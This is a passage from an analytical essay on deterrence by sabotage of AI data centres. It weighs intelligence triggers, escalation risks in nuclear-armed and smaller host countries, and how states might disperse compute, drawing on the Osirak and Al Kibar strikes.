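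Hendrycks and Khoja would treat an intelligence recursion as the trigger. They say most forecasts expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. MIRI replies that it could happen too fast for a foreign government to notice and respond. The change might also be too gradual to give a clear trigger, since developers already use AI in research and can hand over a little more of the work with each new model. Overhead images would not show whether the AI systems in a building were designing their successors or answering customers' questions.

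Counting chips would not solve this. American officials might mistake a Chinese stockpile of advanced chips, meant for a national cloud service, for a dash to superintelligence, as AI Frontiers points out. They could also underestimate a developer that has few chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals.

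Even good intelligence could pick out the wrong cluster. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has 20 large clusters and one of them is doing dangerous work. Its enemy's analysts would correctly identify that one 90 per cent of the time, but would also raise a false alarm about each harmless cluster 10 per cent of the time. The chance that a cluster they flag is the dangerous one would be:

**0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 32%**

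About two out of three alarms would be false. If the false-alarm rate were cut to 1 per cent, 83 per cent of alarms would be true. Analysts could rule out other uses for Al Kibar from the building's design, but AI chips have so many uses that it is much harder to work out their purpose from the building that houses them.

Governments have not stated their red lines on AI. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) calls them unclear and does not settle how provocative an attack on AI infrastructure would be. According to the CNAS report, AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment.

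Hendrycks and Khoja think some vagueness is useful. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has wanted to test the limit. But everyone recognises a wrecked power grid as an attack. Training a large model is a normal commercial activity, so a developer could cross a vague limit without meaning to. After a strike, the developer's government might not know what it had to stop doing to avoid another. Assad had no such doubt after the Al Kibar strike, because he knew he had built a secret reactor.

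MIRI suggests a trigger that is easier to see and comes much earlier, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. That trigger would be closer to the reactor cases, but it would cover a lot of harmless work. Several American campuses were drawing more than 800 megawatts by November 2026, so a strict limit on size would already be too late unless their owners agreed to shrink them.

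Inspections could make a later trigger workable, but *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat of attack to win access for inspectors, while the attacker needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI considers this circular. A government could avoid the circularity by threatening other assets until its rival opened its data centres, but that would widen the dispute before anyone had bombed a cluster.

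### Would the victim have Iraq's or Syria's reasons to hold back?

#### Weakness, or another war

Saddam was fighting Iran and could barely reach Israel. Assad could reach Israel but probably expected to lose a war. Neither description fits the United States or China, which have the most advanced AI developers. Each has missiles that can reach the other's territory, and each could retaliate with cyberattacks, trade restrictions or strikes on the other's ships and bases.

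A crisis elsewhere would restrain the United States and China only if it was not between the two of them. Delaney notes that if they were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on American soil to damage AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish. But such a strike would be part of a larger war, and the victim would have no reason to think its enemy's aims were limited to one cluster.

#### Hiding the attack

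Syria could conceal what it had lost because few people knew about the reactor and nobody depended on it. A commercial cluster has staff, suppliers, neighbours and often customers. If it serves a popular model, millions of people may notice a problem within minutes. Commercial satellites can photograph the damage, and a company listed on an American stock exchange would have to tell its investors about a loss of that size.

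But outsiders can't tell from an outage alone what caused it. A cluster used only for training could stop without any customer noticing, and its owner could blame a fire or an electrical fault. Covert sabotage would therefore be easier to deny than an air raid. China could also conceal an attack more easily than the United States, because it controls its press more tightly. And a government with a secret military AI project would have the same motive as Assad to keep quiet.

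Austin Carson's work on secret wars suggests that even a poorly kept secret can help keep a conflict limited, as long as neither government officially confirms it. Both governments could stay silent about an unexplained fire, but that would be much harder after a missile strike in Indiana, because Congress would demand to know who fired the missile.

#### A promise of no further strikes

Israel reportedly assured Assad that it planned no further attacks. The assurance was fairly believable because Israel had destroyed his only known reactor. After a strike on one AI cluster, the developer would still have others, and the attacker would still have reason to hit them. Delaying the developer by even six months would require destroying 60 per cent of its compute, so a victim that did this calculation would expect more attacks.

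In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study the related problem of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two reasons why such a promise is hard to believe. The balance of power may shift so far that the United States would gain a huge amount and lose little by breaking the promise, and the people in charge may change or come to want different things.

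Both problems would also affect a promise not to strike again. Even if the attacker's leaders meant it, their successors might not, and either might break it after a new breakthrough at one of the surviving clusters. Breaking a public promise would damage the attacker's reputation, but that probably wouldn't deter an attacker that believed its survival was at stake.

The promise would not have to be perfect, however. Patell and Guest note that a frightened government may only need enough reassurance to make war look like the worse choice. A promise might give that reassurance if the attacker tied it to something both sides could check, such as a limit on the size of training runs. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise in advance not to attack each other's AI progress. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for this to be enough, and treats it as a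 first step.

### A cluster in a country with nuclear weapons

If China fired missiles at Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, the people working there would be the first victims. Anthropic would lose perhaps a third of its compute, Amazon would lose equipment worth tens of billions of dollars, and many customers would lose a service they used at work.

The president would have to respond, since a foreign state would have attacked American territory and probably killed Americans. The United States would have a much clearer right to self-defence than Israel had in 1981, because an armed attack would already have happened. It could also call on its NATO allies. China would see even a privately owned cluster as more than a commercial target. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers regarded Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension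 of American state power.

The choice of weapon could widen the conflict before the United States knew what the target was. China's known intercontinental missiles are built to carry nuclear warheads. American radar could track one towards Indiana but could not show whether its warhead was nuclear, and the president would have only minutes to decide whether a nuclear attack had begun. A strike from a submarine or by smuggled drones would avoid some of this danger, but would give the United States a reason to hunt for other Chinese submarines or smuggled drones.

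An American attack on China would carry similar risks. Huawei's campus at Horinger is in Inner Mongolia, hundreds of kilometres from the coast, so American aircraft would probably have to suppress Chinese air defences to reach it. Israel reportedly hit one radar site on the way to Al Kibar, and Assad overlooked it. China could not overlook such attacks so easily, because its air defences also protect its nuclear forces, and it has built a field of missile silos in the same region. It could mistake an attack meant only to clear a path to a data centre for the start of an attempt to disarm it.

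The most limited reply would be to destroy a similar cluster in the attacker's country. Both governments could then claim to be even. But this exchange would hurt China more than the United States, because China has less computing power, so China might choose a different kind of target. Iran made a similar choice in March 2026, when it attacked Amazon's data centres. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, describes those attacks as retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign, which was not about data centres.

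An exchange of strikes between nuclear-armed countries can stay limited. In May 2025 India bombed what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan and described the attack as measured and non-escalatory. Pakistan retaliated anyway, and the two countries traded air and missile strikes until a ceasefire four days after the first attack. The fighting stayed well short of nuclear war.

### A foreign-owned cluster in a smaller country

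Stargate UAE, the campus for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates, is an example of the other case. An attack on it would mainly harm the workers there, the Emirati and American companies that paid for it, and the businesses that depended on it, while OpenAI would lose only part of its compute.

The duty to respond would be less clear. The campus is in the UAE, so the UAE would be the country under attack. The United States would have a weaker claim to self-defence over the loss of an American company's property abroad than over an attack on Indiana. Each government could therefore leave the response to the other, and the UAE might prefer compensation and better air defences to a war it could lose. These conditions are closer to those that restrained Iraq.

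Several things could still draw the United States in. The strike might kill American engineers, or the US military might depend on the cluster. American troops are based in the UAE, so an attacker might hit their air defences to reach the campus. The United States might also respond simply to show other host countries that it would protect them.

A company's work for one army can also make its sites in other countries targets. Forever Wars' *When The War Goes AI, The Data Centers Will Be Targets* reports that Iran hit a Microsoft data centre in Be'er Sheva, Israel, during the war of June 2025. Iran's Revolutionary Guards argued that Microsoft's close work with the Israeli military made the company part of the war effort. By that reasoning, an attacker that struck one company's cluster could go on to strike its offices, and then other companies with military contracts.

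Iran's target list grew in 2026 to include 29 technology facilities in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, according to a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited in Small Wars Journal (2026). An Iranian spokesman said Iran would attack the Stargate campus if the United States carried out President Donald Trump's threat to bomb Iran's power and desalination plants. The campus was a valuable American asset within range, so Iran could use it as leverage in a dispute that had little to do with AI.

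All this happened during a war, so it cannot show how the UAE or the United States would react to a single attack in peacetime. A peacetime strike on a cluster in a small country would probably be more likely to stay limited than one on Indiana or Inner Mongolia. But it would do less to stop a leading American developer, which has most of its chips at home. The exception would be a developer with nearly all its compute in one foreign country. Even then, a rival might do better to press the host to close the cluster, much as Israel tried pressing Iraq's suppliers before it bombed Osirak.

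### Would the work move out of sight?

After 1981 Iraq hid its nuclear work and spread it over several sites. A government that lost an AI cluster would have similar reasons to hide what remained and split it up. Mazarr wants the United States to conceal, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure before any attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making that infrastructure more resilient, so that an enemy would gain less from attacking.

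MAIM, by contrast, can deter only while clusters remain exposed. Its supporters want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to be easily built underground.

The power figures support the view that a single large campus would be hard to hide. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment could give off about 41 times as much heat as a 25-megawatt reactor like Al Kibar, whose cooling pipes helped reveal it. A gigawatt campus would also need large power lines or its own power station, and cooling equipment that satellites could see.

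Smaller sites would be easier to disguise. If a developer divided the same computing equipment among 50 sites, each would draw about 21 megawatts, less than the heat output of Al Kibar. Thousands of ordinary data centres already exist, so the developer would only have to hide what each site was used for, and a satellite image would not show whether its chips were training a model or running a bank's software.

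Splitting a training run between distant sites can slow it down, and Google DeepMind's test of training over fairly ordinary links used only a small model. A developer would need time to adapt its largest runs to work this way. Intelligence agencies could also look for unusual data traffic or trace chip purchases. Uranium enrichment is far easier to hide, because modern centrifuges could enrich enough for a bomb in a year using less than a ten-thousandth of New Carlisle's power.

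A developer would therefore find it hard to hide a leading cluster in one place, but could probably spread much of the work over sites that attract little attention. Its government might also shut out foreign inspectors, as Iran did, removing the checks that MAIM's supporters hope to build. The attacker would then know less about the project than before the strike, and would have to hit more places to stop it.
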